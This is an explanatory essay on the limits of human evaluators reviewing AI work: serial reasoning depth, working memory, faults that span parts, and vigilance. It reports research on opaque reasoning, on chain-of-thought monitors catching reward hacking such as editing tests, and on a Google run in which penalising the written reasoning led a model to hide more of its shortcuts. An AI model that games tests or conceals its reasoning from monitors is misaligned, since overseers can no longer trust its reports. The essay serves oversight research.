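A long queue pushes reviewers to skim, or the team to let some changes through without human review. The Claude Code team skips human review when its classifier marks a change as not needing human approval. A fault in one of those changes that the AI reviewers miss will reach users unless something else stops it. The team could estimate how often this happens by having people review a random 300 of the exempt changes. If they found no faults, the fault rate would probably be below 1%, but with a thousand exempt changes a week, there could still be up to ten faulty ones each week.

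## The speed and depth of step-by-step reasoning

Extra reviewers can shorten a queue, but they can't speed up reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before. People can share the work of adding up 1,024 numbers. If 512 people each add one pair, 256 people can then add those results in pairs, and the total is ready after ten rounds. But suppose someone squares a four-digit number, keeps the middle four digits of the result (written with eight digits), and repeats. Starting from 1234, the square is 01522756, which gives 5227, then 3215, then 3362. Nobody can start the twentieth squaring before the nineteenth is finished, so helpers can't speed up the work unless they calculate every possible case in advance.

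The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Squaring a number twenty times in a row, for example, has a depth of twenty. Code review is often serial too. To find out whether an export still checks permissions, an engineer may have to follow a request from one function to the next, and she can't tell which file to open third until she has read the second.

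### How long a step takes

In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits, then showed them another digit and timed how quickly they could say whether it was in the set. Each extra memorised digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response. Sternberg concluded that people compare the new digit with the memorised ones one at a time, at about 26 comparisons a second. Other psychologists later showed that searching all the digits at once could produce the same pattern if the search slowed as the set grew, so 38 milliseconds may not be the length of a single step. The figure still usefully indicates how fast simple, automatic mental operations are.

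Deliberate steps take much longer. An adult needs about a second for a sum like 7 + 6, and the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell estimated that a small task made up of several such operations takes about ten seconds. Squaring a four-digit number with pencil and paper takes a minute or more, so twenty squarings would take at least twenty minutes.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why it is misleading to compare these times with the clock speed of a computer chip, as people sometimes do. An AI chip ticks about a billion times a second and a neuron typically fires between 1 and 100 times, which makes AI seem at least ten million times faster, but one tick is far too short for a useful piece of work. The A100, a chip from 2020, needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a model's work, and about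 100 microseconds to do one efficiently. A forward pass might need 200 efficient ones in sequence, which takes 20 milliseconds and limits the model to 50 tokens a second. Services on newer, faster hardware reach 750 or 981 tokens a second, or little more than a millisecond per token.

A better comparison is the time a model and a person take over the same step of reasoning. If a step takes a model 20 tokens to write and a person five seconds to think through, the model needs 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second, or 0.027 seconds at 750. That makes it about 12 to 190 times as fast. Clock speed matters more when an agent writes and runs a program, since ordinary software can do all twenty squarings in well under a millisecond.

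### Why one forward pass has a fixed depth

Most language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer works on every token at once and passes its results up to the next. It can use what the layer below worked out about earlier tokens, but nothing from higher layers. If a model works out an intermediate result in layer 10, only layers 11 and above can build on it. A model with 60 layers therefore has at most 60 stages for steps that depend on each other before it has to produce a token.

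*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer prompt gives the network more to do in parallel but no more layers to do it in. Writing out a chain of thought lets the model take more steps in sequence, because each new token goes back in at the first layer. A model that works out the first squaring and writes down 5227 has all its layers available again for the second. The number of steps it can take then depends on how much it can write.

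He and colleagues tested this on the task of finding the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Small four-layer transformers solved it at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements, when they wrote out the running result after each one. When the researchers erased this record before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance. Replacing the record with filler text did not help. The team's theorems imply that the same would happen to any transformer on long enough inputs, however it was trained.

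Open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) also depended on their written reasoning in two sets of competition mathematics problems. Erasing the reasoning lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them, but shuffling whole sentences barely lowered it, since the models could still find the answer with the sentences in any order.

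Models rely much less on written steps for questions of fact. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three older open models with and without written steps. The steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by less than 5 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about knowledge. The models may have seen some of the multiple-choice questions in training, which would make the steps look less necessary than they are. But if a model can recall an answer in a single pass, an evaluator may have no working to read, and any explanation the model adds afterwards isn't a record of how it reached the answer.

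### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) proposes a way to measure how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down. This measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation between one readable result and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable results are the tokens.

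The measure breaks a network down into elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or transforms one. Operations that don't depend on each other count as simultaneous. Multiplying four pairs of numbers and adding up the products therefore has a depth of three, one for the multiplications and two for the rounds of addition. If f_u is the function that computes a readable result u from earlier readable results, then

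opaque serial depth = the maximum, over all u, of Depth(f_u)

Depth(f_u) is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes f_u. The size limit excludes circuits that store the answer to every possible input in a table. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of circuits they could construct. This gives an upper bound on Depth(f_u), because a shallower circuit might exist. They calculated these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts.

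| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The bound on depth for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 to the bound, so a longer prompt gives a model little room for deeper unseen reasoning. The figures count additions and multiplications, and a single step of an argument could take hundreds or thousands of these, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model can silently work through an argument with 11,662 steps.

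The measure is more useful for comparing designs. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers back in as the next input without turning them into words. If nobody can read those numbers, 10,000 passes form a single opaque computation. For a network like the largest Gemma 3, this would raise the bound from about 12,000 to over 100 million. If a model also kept a memory of unreadable numbers from one query to the next, the network's size and the length of the text would no longer set a bound.

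Opaque depth depends on which results count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding this takes judgement. They suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the result alone, and whether training pushed the result to resemble human writing. An ordinary chain of thought does well on both checks. But if further training turned it into a shorthand people couldn't read, the opaque depth would increase sharply, even though the network's layers hadn't changed.

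The question became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The reported technique is "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the chief scientist had also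 co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

How much this matters depends on how many times the model repeats its layers. If it ran them eight times for each token, its opaque depth would be about eight times as great but still limited, so it would still need to write out steps for longer problems. If it could repeat them any number of times, that limit would disappear.

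### How many steps models take without writing

Researchers have to find out by experiment how many reasoning steps a model can fit into one forward pass. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (April 2026) used a puzzle in which several branches of equal length start from one central point. The model sees a list of all the connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch. It has to answer immediately, without writing any steps, by naming the first point on that branch after the centre. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the reliable method is to trace the right one back from its end, one connection at a time.

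The researchers trained each model on puzzles of a single length, with feedback only on the final answer. A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch reached three steps. Fine-tuned versions of the far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. The team could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven when they put examples in its prompt. They counted a length as reached if the model did even slightly, but detectably, better than guessing, which is a lenient standard. Larger models coped much better with additional branches but only slightly better with longer ones.

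The puzzle is not hard for a model that can write out the route. When the researchers taught models to do this, the models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates. GPT-4o's results also showed that the difficulty of solving the puzzle silently lay partly in learning how. GPT-4o learned nothing from training on six-step puzzles, but after training on five-step ones it could solve some puzzles with up to eight steps. It could therefore carry out a longer silent computation than it could discover from final answers alone. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles.

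In November, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, showed how much the training matters. They added a small component that tried to read each intermediate point of the route from the model's internal numbers, and they trained the model to make those points readable. They then removed the component, so the model's design was unchanged. With the same number of training steps, the method took Qwen3-1.7B from 2 steps along the route to 18, and Qwen3-4B from 3 to 15. With fewer branches and longer training, some models reached 31.

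The two papers count steps differently. Ashuach and colleagues count the moves back along the branch, which is one fewer than the number of points on it, so the earlier three, five and seven become two, four and six on their scale. This doesn't affect the increase of at least fivefold, because Ashuach and colleagues trained the same models both ways and counted the steps identically.

This rules out the broad reading of *The Depth Ceiling*, that transformers cannot plan more than a few steps without writing them out. It doesn't rule out the narrower conclusion that models have trouble discovering long silent computations when training rewards only the final answer. The number of layers also still limits silent computation, since the new method helps a model use its layers better but doesn't add any.

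The implications for models in use are less clear. The November method needs a correct label for every intermediate step, and Ashuach and colleagues do not show that silent reasoning this deep would emerge without such labels. Ordinary training data do, however, contain easy and hard versions of many problems, and training on a similar mixture was enough for small transformers to reach 15 steps. GPT-5.4 was presumably trained on plenty of both and still stopped at seven, which is somewhat reassuring. But that model dates from March 2026, developers have released stronger ones since, and tracing a branch is only one kind of reasoning.

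An evaluator can no longer tell from a model's design alone whether it has to write out a ten-step plan. She also needs to know how the developer trained it, which outsiders often can't find out.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Models still do most of their long reasoning in writing, which leaves a record that people can check in any order, even though the model produced it one step at a time. Starting with a number and squaring each result to get the next takes twenty consecutive steps for twenty squarings, but once they are written out, twenty people can each check one at the same time, using only two numbers from the page. Dividing up the checking helps less in ordinary reasoning, because a step may depend on a remark thirty pages earlier, and the overall plan can be bad even if every step is valid.

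The record may also be too long for a person to read. GPT-6 Astra, for example, might produce 52,000 tokens on a hard task. Reading only a sample of the steps is a poor substitute, because it can miss a wrong step that invalidates everything after it.

Written reasoning can be very informative when someone does read it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task as intended. For instance, a coding agent might make a test pass by changing the test. Monitors that read the chain of thought caught reward hacking far more effectively than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The monitors were AI models, but a person reading the same text has the same advantage. The model may write that it is about to change the test, whereas a person reading only the finished code would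 have to notice the change herself.

A model's written reasoning is more likely to show its real working when the model needs it to solve the problem. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model had to solve a difficult science question while making its reasoning look as if it were about another subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not fool a monitor without help. They probably had to write down their real working to solve the problem, which left little room to disguise it.

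This is good evidence about those two models, but it may not hold for later ones. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the relevant test did not yet exist. The theorems of He and colleagues also don't show that a model must write its reasoning clearly. They show that certain tasks require the model to use the content of its chain, which would be equally true of a chain that no human could understand.

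### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Penalising a model for admitting to shortcuts in its reasoning can lead it to take them without saying so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage that Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

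Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If these features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter.

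The report also describes a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the training process. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. *CoT Monitoring* found a similar effect in 2025, when heavy training against a monitor taught agents to hide their intentions while they kept cheating.

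Google's figures also show how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions involve a shortcut and that honest solutions never mention one. With 11.2% of shortcuts unmentioned, a solution whose reasoning looks clean has a probability of

(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

of involving a shortcut after all. With 36.4% unmentioned, the probability is 3.9%. Reading the reasoning still helps, since the risk was 10% before, but a clean record leaves about three times as much risk as it did at the start of training. An admission is as damning as ever. Evaluators should therefore treat a confession in the chain of thought as strong evidence of a fault and the lack of one as weak evidence of good work, and the second part depends on a training history they may not know.

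How much the chain of thought would help the engineer review the overnight pull request depends on why the agent removed the permission check. The agent may have traced the check through several files and decided that another function made it redundant. That takes many steps, so the agent probably wrote them down, and the engineer can read the other function to check the claim. But if the agent deleted the check because an error message pointed to that line, the reasoning is only one or two steps long and may not be written down, in which case she would have to find the fault in the code.

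## How many things can be held in mind at once

An engineer judging whether a second function makes a deleted permission check redundant has to remember what the first function did while she reads the second. She holds this in her working memory, which is small. She can look back at the code, but by then she may have forgotten why she opened the second file.

### From seven items to four chunks

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard single tones and had to identify each from a known set. They managed about 2.5 bits per judgement, enough to tell five or six tones apart (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). In the other, people repeated lists and could recall about seven items. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two numbers was a coincidence.

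Miller was more interested in how people get around the limit on memory. That limit depends on the number of items, not on how much information each one carries. Someone who hears the binary digits 101000100111 has twelve items to remember. If she has learned to convert each group of three into a digit from 0 to 7, she only has to remember 5, 0, 4 and 7, and can work out the original string from them.

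Each of those groups is a chunk. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with other chunks in use at the time. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are four chunks for someone who recognises the acronyms FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, and twelve for someone who doesn't.

Chunking makes the size of the store hard to measure, because a person who repeats seven digits may have held seven items or three groups. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that make grouping difficult. In some, people see a large array of items too briefly to combine them. In others, they keep repeating one word so that they can't silently rehearse the list. Cowan also looked for sudden changes in performance. For example, people can count up to about four dots quickly and accurately, but become slower and less accurate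 beyond that. The results pointed to a limit of three to five chunks, averaging about four. Cowan's later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives the same range for young adults.

The argument is slightly circular. Few of the studies measured chunks directly, so Cowan assumed that their designs had prevented grouping, then took the agreement among their results as a sign that he was right. But so many different tasks would be unlikely to produce similar results if people were grouping items freely in all of them.

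Experts hold more because their chunks are larger. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Chase and Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Similarly, an experienced engineer can treat forty lines of code as one chunk, "the login check", and have room for three more.

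Treating several things as one hides their details, as *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates with speed. Speed involves three variables, because it is distance divided by time, but a driver can reduce it to one by reading a needle on a dial. While she thinks of speed as the needle's position, she can't work out how it would change if the journey took longer. Likewise, an engineer who thinks of forty lines of code as "the login check" is no longer thinking about exactly what they check.

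### Slots, resources and interference

Psychologists disagree about why working memory holds so little. According to slot theories, it has a fixed number of places, and an item either gets one or is lost. In resource theories, people can spread a limited supply of something like attention over any number of items, but they remember each one less precisely as the number grows. In interference theories, the items remain available, but people confuse them with one another when they try to use them.

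Tests of colour memory can help distinguish slot theories from resource theories. In these tests, people see some coloured squares and later pick one square's colour from a continuous scale. A simple slot theory predicts equally precise answers for up to about four squares and guesses beyond that, while a resource theory predicts that precision falls as soon as there are two. Interference is harder to isolate. Cowan notes that it is nearly impossible to tell whether people forget because time has passed or because other material has interfered, since other material usually arrives as time passes.

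The theories predict different mistakes in checking. If memory has a fixed number of slots, an engineer who runs out of them forgets that a function has a condition. If memory is a limited resource spread across items, she remembers the condition only vaguely. If items interfere with each other, she remembers the condition clearly but attaches it to the wrong function, especially when several functions look alike. She may not notice this last mistake, because nothing seems to be missing.

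### How many variables people can relate

Counting items leaves out how they fit together. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring a task's load by how many things a person has to relate at once. For example, "John loves Mary" relates two things, and "John gives Mary a book" relates three.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* Each problem presented a bar graph of invented results and an incomplete description, which participants had to complete so that it matched the graph. The 30 participants were academics and graduate students with experience of reading such data. A simple graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. This two-way interaction takes four bars to show.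 If the difference between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way and takes eight bars. A four-way interaction takes 16 bars and a five-way one takes 32.

A harder problem therefore also contains more information. To separate difficulty from the amount of information, the researchers compared a pair of two-way problems with a single three-way problem that had the same total number of bars and about as much text. They did the same for three-way and four-way problems. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems.

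This is a limit on grasping a relationship all at once. Anyone with a pencil can calculate a five-way interaction from 32 bars by taking 31 differences, each between only two numbers. Mathematicians routinely work in more than five dimensions, using notation that lets them handle a few at a time. Halford's remark to the university that people could not understand a five-dimensional world therefore goes too far. The study also tested thirty people on one type of problem, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the long, nested sentences.

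Halford also warned that overloaded people may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves something out. Suppose a medical-records program leaks a patient's record only when four things are true: a scheduled job asks for the record, the patient has changed clinics, the old clinic's copy is still in temporary storage, and emergency access is switched on. Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 cases, one of which causes the leak. An engineer who forgets about emergency access, and so pictures it as off, checks only eight cases, correctly finds no fault in them, and probably feels she has been thorough.

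### What a million-token window measures

Leading models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 52 hours to read. This limit, the context window, determines how much text the model can consult, not how much of that text it can combine correctly when it works out the next token. Comparing a million tokens with the four chunks a person can hold therefore doesn't show that a model's working memory is hundreds of thousands of times larger.

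Some results for the 54 open models in Hou and colleagues' *CogBattery* show the difference.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nine digits in order | 32.7% correct | 75.0% correct |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96.1% correct | 61.1% correct |
| Recalling letters after solving sums in between | 76.3% correct | 58.2% correct |

A model that can repeat nine digits has room for three, so the models that failed to repeat three digits backwards must have had trouble reversing them. The digits stay in the context window in both tasks, so neither score measures how much a model can store.

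The scores are also limited evidence about the best systems, because the sample included no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The models came from families such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters, and mostly answered without reasoning first. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks, such as reversed digits, n-back and finding routes on a memorised map. The models scored nearly perfectly on all ten. Every model recalled 20 digits without a mistake, while the 50 human participants averaged 6.88. Even the models with 8 billion parameters did well, so the weak results in *CogBattery* are probably due partly to how it presented the tasks and partly to the size of its models.

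Wang and colleagues also limited the models' memory by letting each model write at most four notes about the material and then making it answer from the notes alone. The scores became much more like people's, especially on digit span and n-back, although the models did not always forget the same things people did. An agent on a long job can face a similar limit if its software replaces older text with a summary to make room. It then has only what the summary kept of that text, however large its context window is.

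### Finding an item and using it

In the n-back task, a person or model judges whether each letter in a sequence matches the one n places earlier. The task shows how a model can fail even with every letter in its context. In 2-back with the sequence P, K, T, K, D, T, the fourth letter matches the second, so the right answer there is "match". The sixth letter, T, does not match the K two places earlier, but it does match the T three places earlier, and people often say "match" by mistake. A letter like this, which repeats one at a nearby but wrong position, is called a lure.

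In an n-back task, people have to update their memory with every letter, dropping the oldest and moving the others along. Cowan excludes the task from his estimates because the updating itself may take up storage, which would explain why even 3-back is hard. A model doesn't have to update anything, because when it reaches the sixth letter it can still access all the earlier ones.

A language model retrieves information from earlier text through attention. In each layer, it scores every earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested two explanations for why models still make mistakes. Attention might be too imprecise, putting some weight on a neighbouring letter, or it might find the right letter while the content of other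 letters interferes with the decision.

Gong ran the task on 15 older models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Gong measured performance with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, where zero is chance. The median fell from 2.57 for 1-back to 0.91 for 4-back and 0.52 for 6-back. In 2-back, the models typically accepted 79% of the lures next to the correct position but only 4% of other non-matching letters. The 4% is far below the 33% that the models in *CogBattery* accepted, probably because Gong gave the models solved examples and set the threshold for "match" separately for each model.

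When a model missed a true match, the parts of the network that matter most for the task had usually attended to the right place. They attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses in 2-back, 7% in 3-back and 8% in 4-back. On lures, where the same letter appears in the wrong position, these parts tended to attend to the lure because they respond to matching letters. The model's internal values also encoded that the position was wrong. Using those values, a simple classifier correctly identified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches in 2-back.

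Gong then changed the models' internal workings. Sharpening attention raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Blurring the identity of every letter except the one in the correct position raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. With this help, the largest model did better at 3-back (3.38) than it did unaided at 2-back (2.42). The method can't serve as a general fix because it requires knowing the correct position in advance, but the results are strong evidence that interference causes most of the errors in these models. It is unknown whether the same is true of models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

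Interference would also explain why accuracy can fall even when the text is far shorter than the context window. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, lists of rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. Across 642,430 replacements, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. Even at 95% accuracy, a text with 20 replacements would be entirely right only 36% of the time if errors were independent.

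Kutomanov also reviews experiments with longer texts. Questions in the NoLiMa benchmark share no important words with the answer, so a model might have to infer that somebody who works beside the Eiffel Tower works in Paris. The 13 models tested had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, but with 32,000 tokens of text, 11 scored less than half as well as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. In another experiment, models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value of each item. With the amount of text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. Larger models did better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference.

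The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly perfect on the tasks that Wang and colleagues used, but those tasks involve short texts that fill only a tiny part of a million-token window. Leading models can clearly keep more text available than people can. It is much less certain how far they exceed people at relating many parts of that text, and evaluators should not infer this from the size of the window.

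### Faults that lie between parts

Some errors can be seen only when parts of a work are considered together. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract between a clinic and the company that stores its records. Clause 4 requires the company to delete all records within 30 days after the contract ends, and clause 37 lets the clinic request a copy of them for up to 60 days after it ends. Each clause is clear and fairly standard on its own, but if the clinic requests its records on day 45, they will already have been deleted.

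A lawyer could read every word of the contract and still approve it. To notice the fault, she has to remember the 30 days when she reaches clause 37, many pages later, or think to go back for them. If she stores clause 4 as a single chunk, "they delete the data afterwards", she keeps the part that matters for privacy but loses the number. In P(catch), s is 1 because she has examined the faulty part. She also knows everything she needs to understand the fault, but she never has both halves of it in mind at once.

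Two pieces of code can also each look correct alone but be wrong together. An export function might leave out a permission check because its callers are supposed to do one, while an overnight job might call that function without checking because exports are supposed to refuse forbidden requests. An agent that writes 9,000 lines, at ten tokens a line, can have all 90,000 tokens in its context window as it writes the last one. The engineer who reviews the code can hold only about four chunks in mind at once and has to scroll to see the rest.

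Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, measured how well people find such faults. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large code changes to which the researchers had added defects. Some defects were much easier to find by combining knowledge of several parts of the code, while others were visible in one place. On average, the developers found the following shares of the defects.

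| Change | Defects spread over several parts | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 76% | 50% |
| Large A | 35% | 35% |
| Large B | 21% | 41% |

Each change contained only one to three spread-out defects, so the percentages depend heavily on how hard those few were to find. Developers also reviewed the small change first, when they were fresh. Still, most of them found its spread-out defect, which suggests that people can find such defects when they have little else to keep in mind.

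Forty-five of the developers also took a working-memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.24 with the number of spread-out defects they found and −0.01 with the number of other defects. Ignoring ties, 0.24 means that in about 62% of pairs of developers, the one with the better memory found more spread-out defects. The correlation is modest, but it appears only for the defects where the theory predicts it. Time spent on the reviews had a stronger correlation with finding spread-out defects, at 0.44, so people can probably make up for an average memory by taking longer.

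### Notes, diagrams and smaller pieces

Writing things down lets the evaluator look at information instead of holding it in memory. A table with 16 rows would show the engineer the emergency-access case she left out, and a diagram of the function calls would save her from reconstructing them in her head. Checklists work partly this way. The Swiss research magazine Horizons reports a University of Zurich study in which checklists made code review more efficient, apparently by reducing the load on memory.

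The order of the material may also help. In an earlier paper, *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum and colleagues point out that review tools list changed files alphabetically and leave reviewers to work out the connections. They recommend placing related parts next to each other, ideally on the same screen, and giving information before the reader needs it. This makes sense if working memory is the limit, but the results were inconclusive when they tested different orders in their experiment with the 50 developers.

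Teams most often deal with large changes by splitting them up. Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 people to review about 100 lines of code with three planted faults. Half received one pull request that combined a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code, and half received the two as separate requests. Splitting reduced false alarms from six to one. Reviewers found 17 faults in the split version and 20 in the combined one, a difference that could easily be chance. The feature and the reorganisation were separate pieces of work, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a fault depends on both.

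Splitting a check among several people can make it worse when the problems lie in how the parts fit together. A contract with 40 clauses contains 780 pairs of clauses. If four lawyers take ten clauses each, every lawyer sees 45 pairs, or 180 in total. No lawyer sees both clauses in the other 600 pairs, so a conflict between two randomly chosen clauses has a 77% chance of being in a pair that no lawyer sees. For a conflict that involves three clauses, the chance that no lawyer sees all three is 95%. Each lawyer has an easier job and may well do it better, but all four can truthfully report that their own clauses are fine when the contract contains a conflict.

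Teams can recover some of this by dividing the work by subject. If one lawyer follows a single subject through the whole contract, such as what happens after the contract ends, she will note clauses 4 and 37 together. A program with 200 functions has 19,900 pairs to consider, but if only 12 functions deal with which clinic a patient belongs to, they form 66 pairs, which one person can go through in an afternoon. This works only for subjects that somebody thought to follow, so a conflict between, say, deletion dates and the payment schedule would still be missed.

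Another approach is to write down what each part assumes and what it guarantees. The export function assumes that its caller has checked permissions, but the overnight job does not guarantee this, so a reviewer who compares the two lists can see the gap without rereading either function. But the lists have to be accurate, and they contain only the assumptions that somebody noticed. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the shared theory behind the ten safety papers would not appear on any list.

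Splitting the overnight pull request into thirty small ones would therefore make each one easier for the engineer to understand, but it could make problems that span several requests harder to notice. One request might remove the permission check from the export function and explain that callers now perform it. Another, which she opens two hours later, might add a caller that doesn't. She could understand each request completely and approve both without noticing that the new caller can run the export with no permission check.

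## Staying alert for rare errors

People detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Both effects make a reviewer more likely to miss an error she is able to understand. An engineer who splits the overnight pull request into thirty small ones may be two hours into reviewing them when she opens the one with the error. She could read the faulty line and not notice the mistake, even though she would be able to explain why it is wrong.

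### Watching for too long

Psychologists call the first effect the vigilance decrement. British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major experiments on it in 1948, after wartime radar operators had missed signals late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for up to two hours, and had to report the occasional double step. After the first half hour, they were clearly missing more double steps.

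Mackworth also tested ways to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes these tests in its review of the 75 years of research that followed. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes prevented most of the decline.

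The decline can also start much sooner than half an hour in. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which people watch a stream of images and try to spot the ones, about one in ten, that stay on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. People get worse at this within three minutes.

These tasks are far duller than reading code, and the decline may be weaker in work that people care about. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites research suggesting that radiologists who read mammograms in a clinic may not show the decline at all. Approving an agent's commands one after another is probably closer to Mackworth's clock, because the decisions are short and similar, and the answer is nearly always the same.

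### Telling tiredness from reluctance

An evaluator who reports fewer faults late in the day may have become worse at recognising them. She may also recognise them as well as before but want more evidence before she speaks up. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations by counting false alarms as well as detections. If H is the hit rate, the share of faulty items she reports, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items she wrongly reports, then

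d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she needs before she reports a fault.

Suppose an engineer catches 84% of faults in the morning and 69% in the afternoon. The table shows two ways this could happen.

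| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Afternoon, tired | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Afternoon, reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

The reluctant engineer can return to her morning performance by reporting the faults she already suspects. The tired engineer needs rest, because if she lowered her criterion enough to catch 84% of faults again, she would wrongly report half of all sound items.

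Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of these explains the vigilance decrement. That year Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity falls. Parasuraman later argued that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

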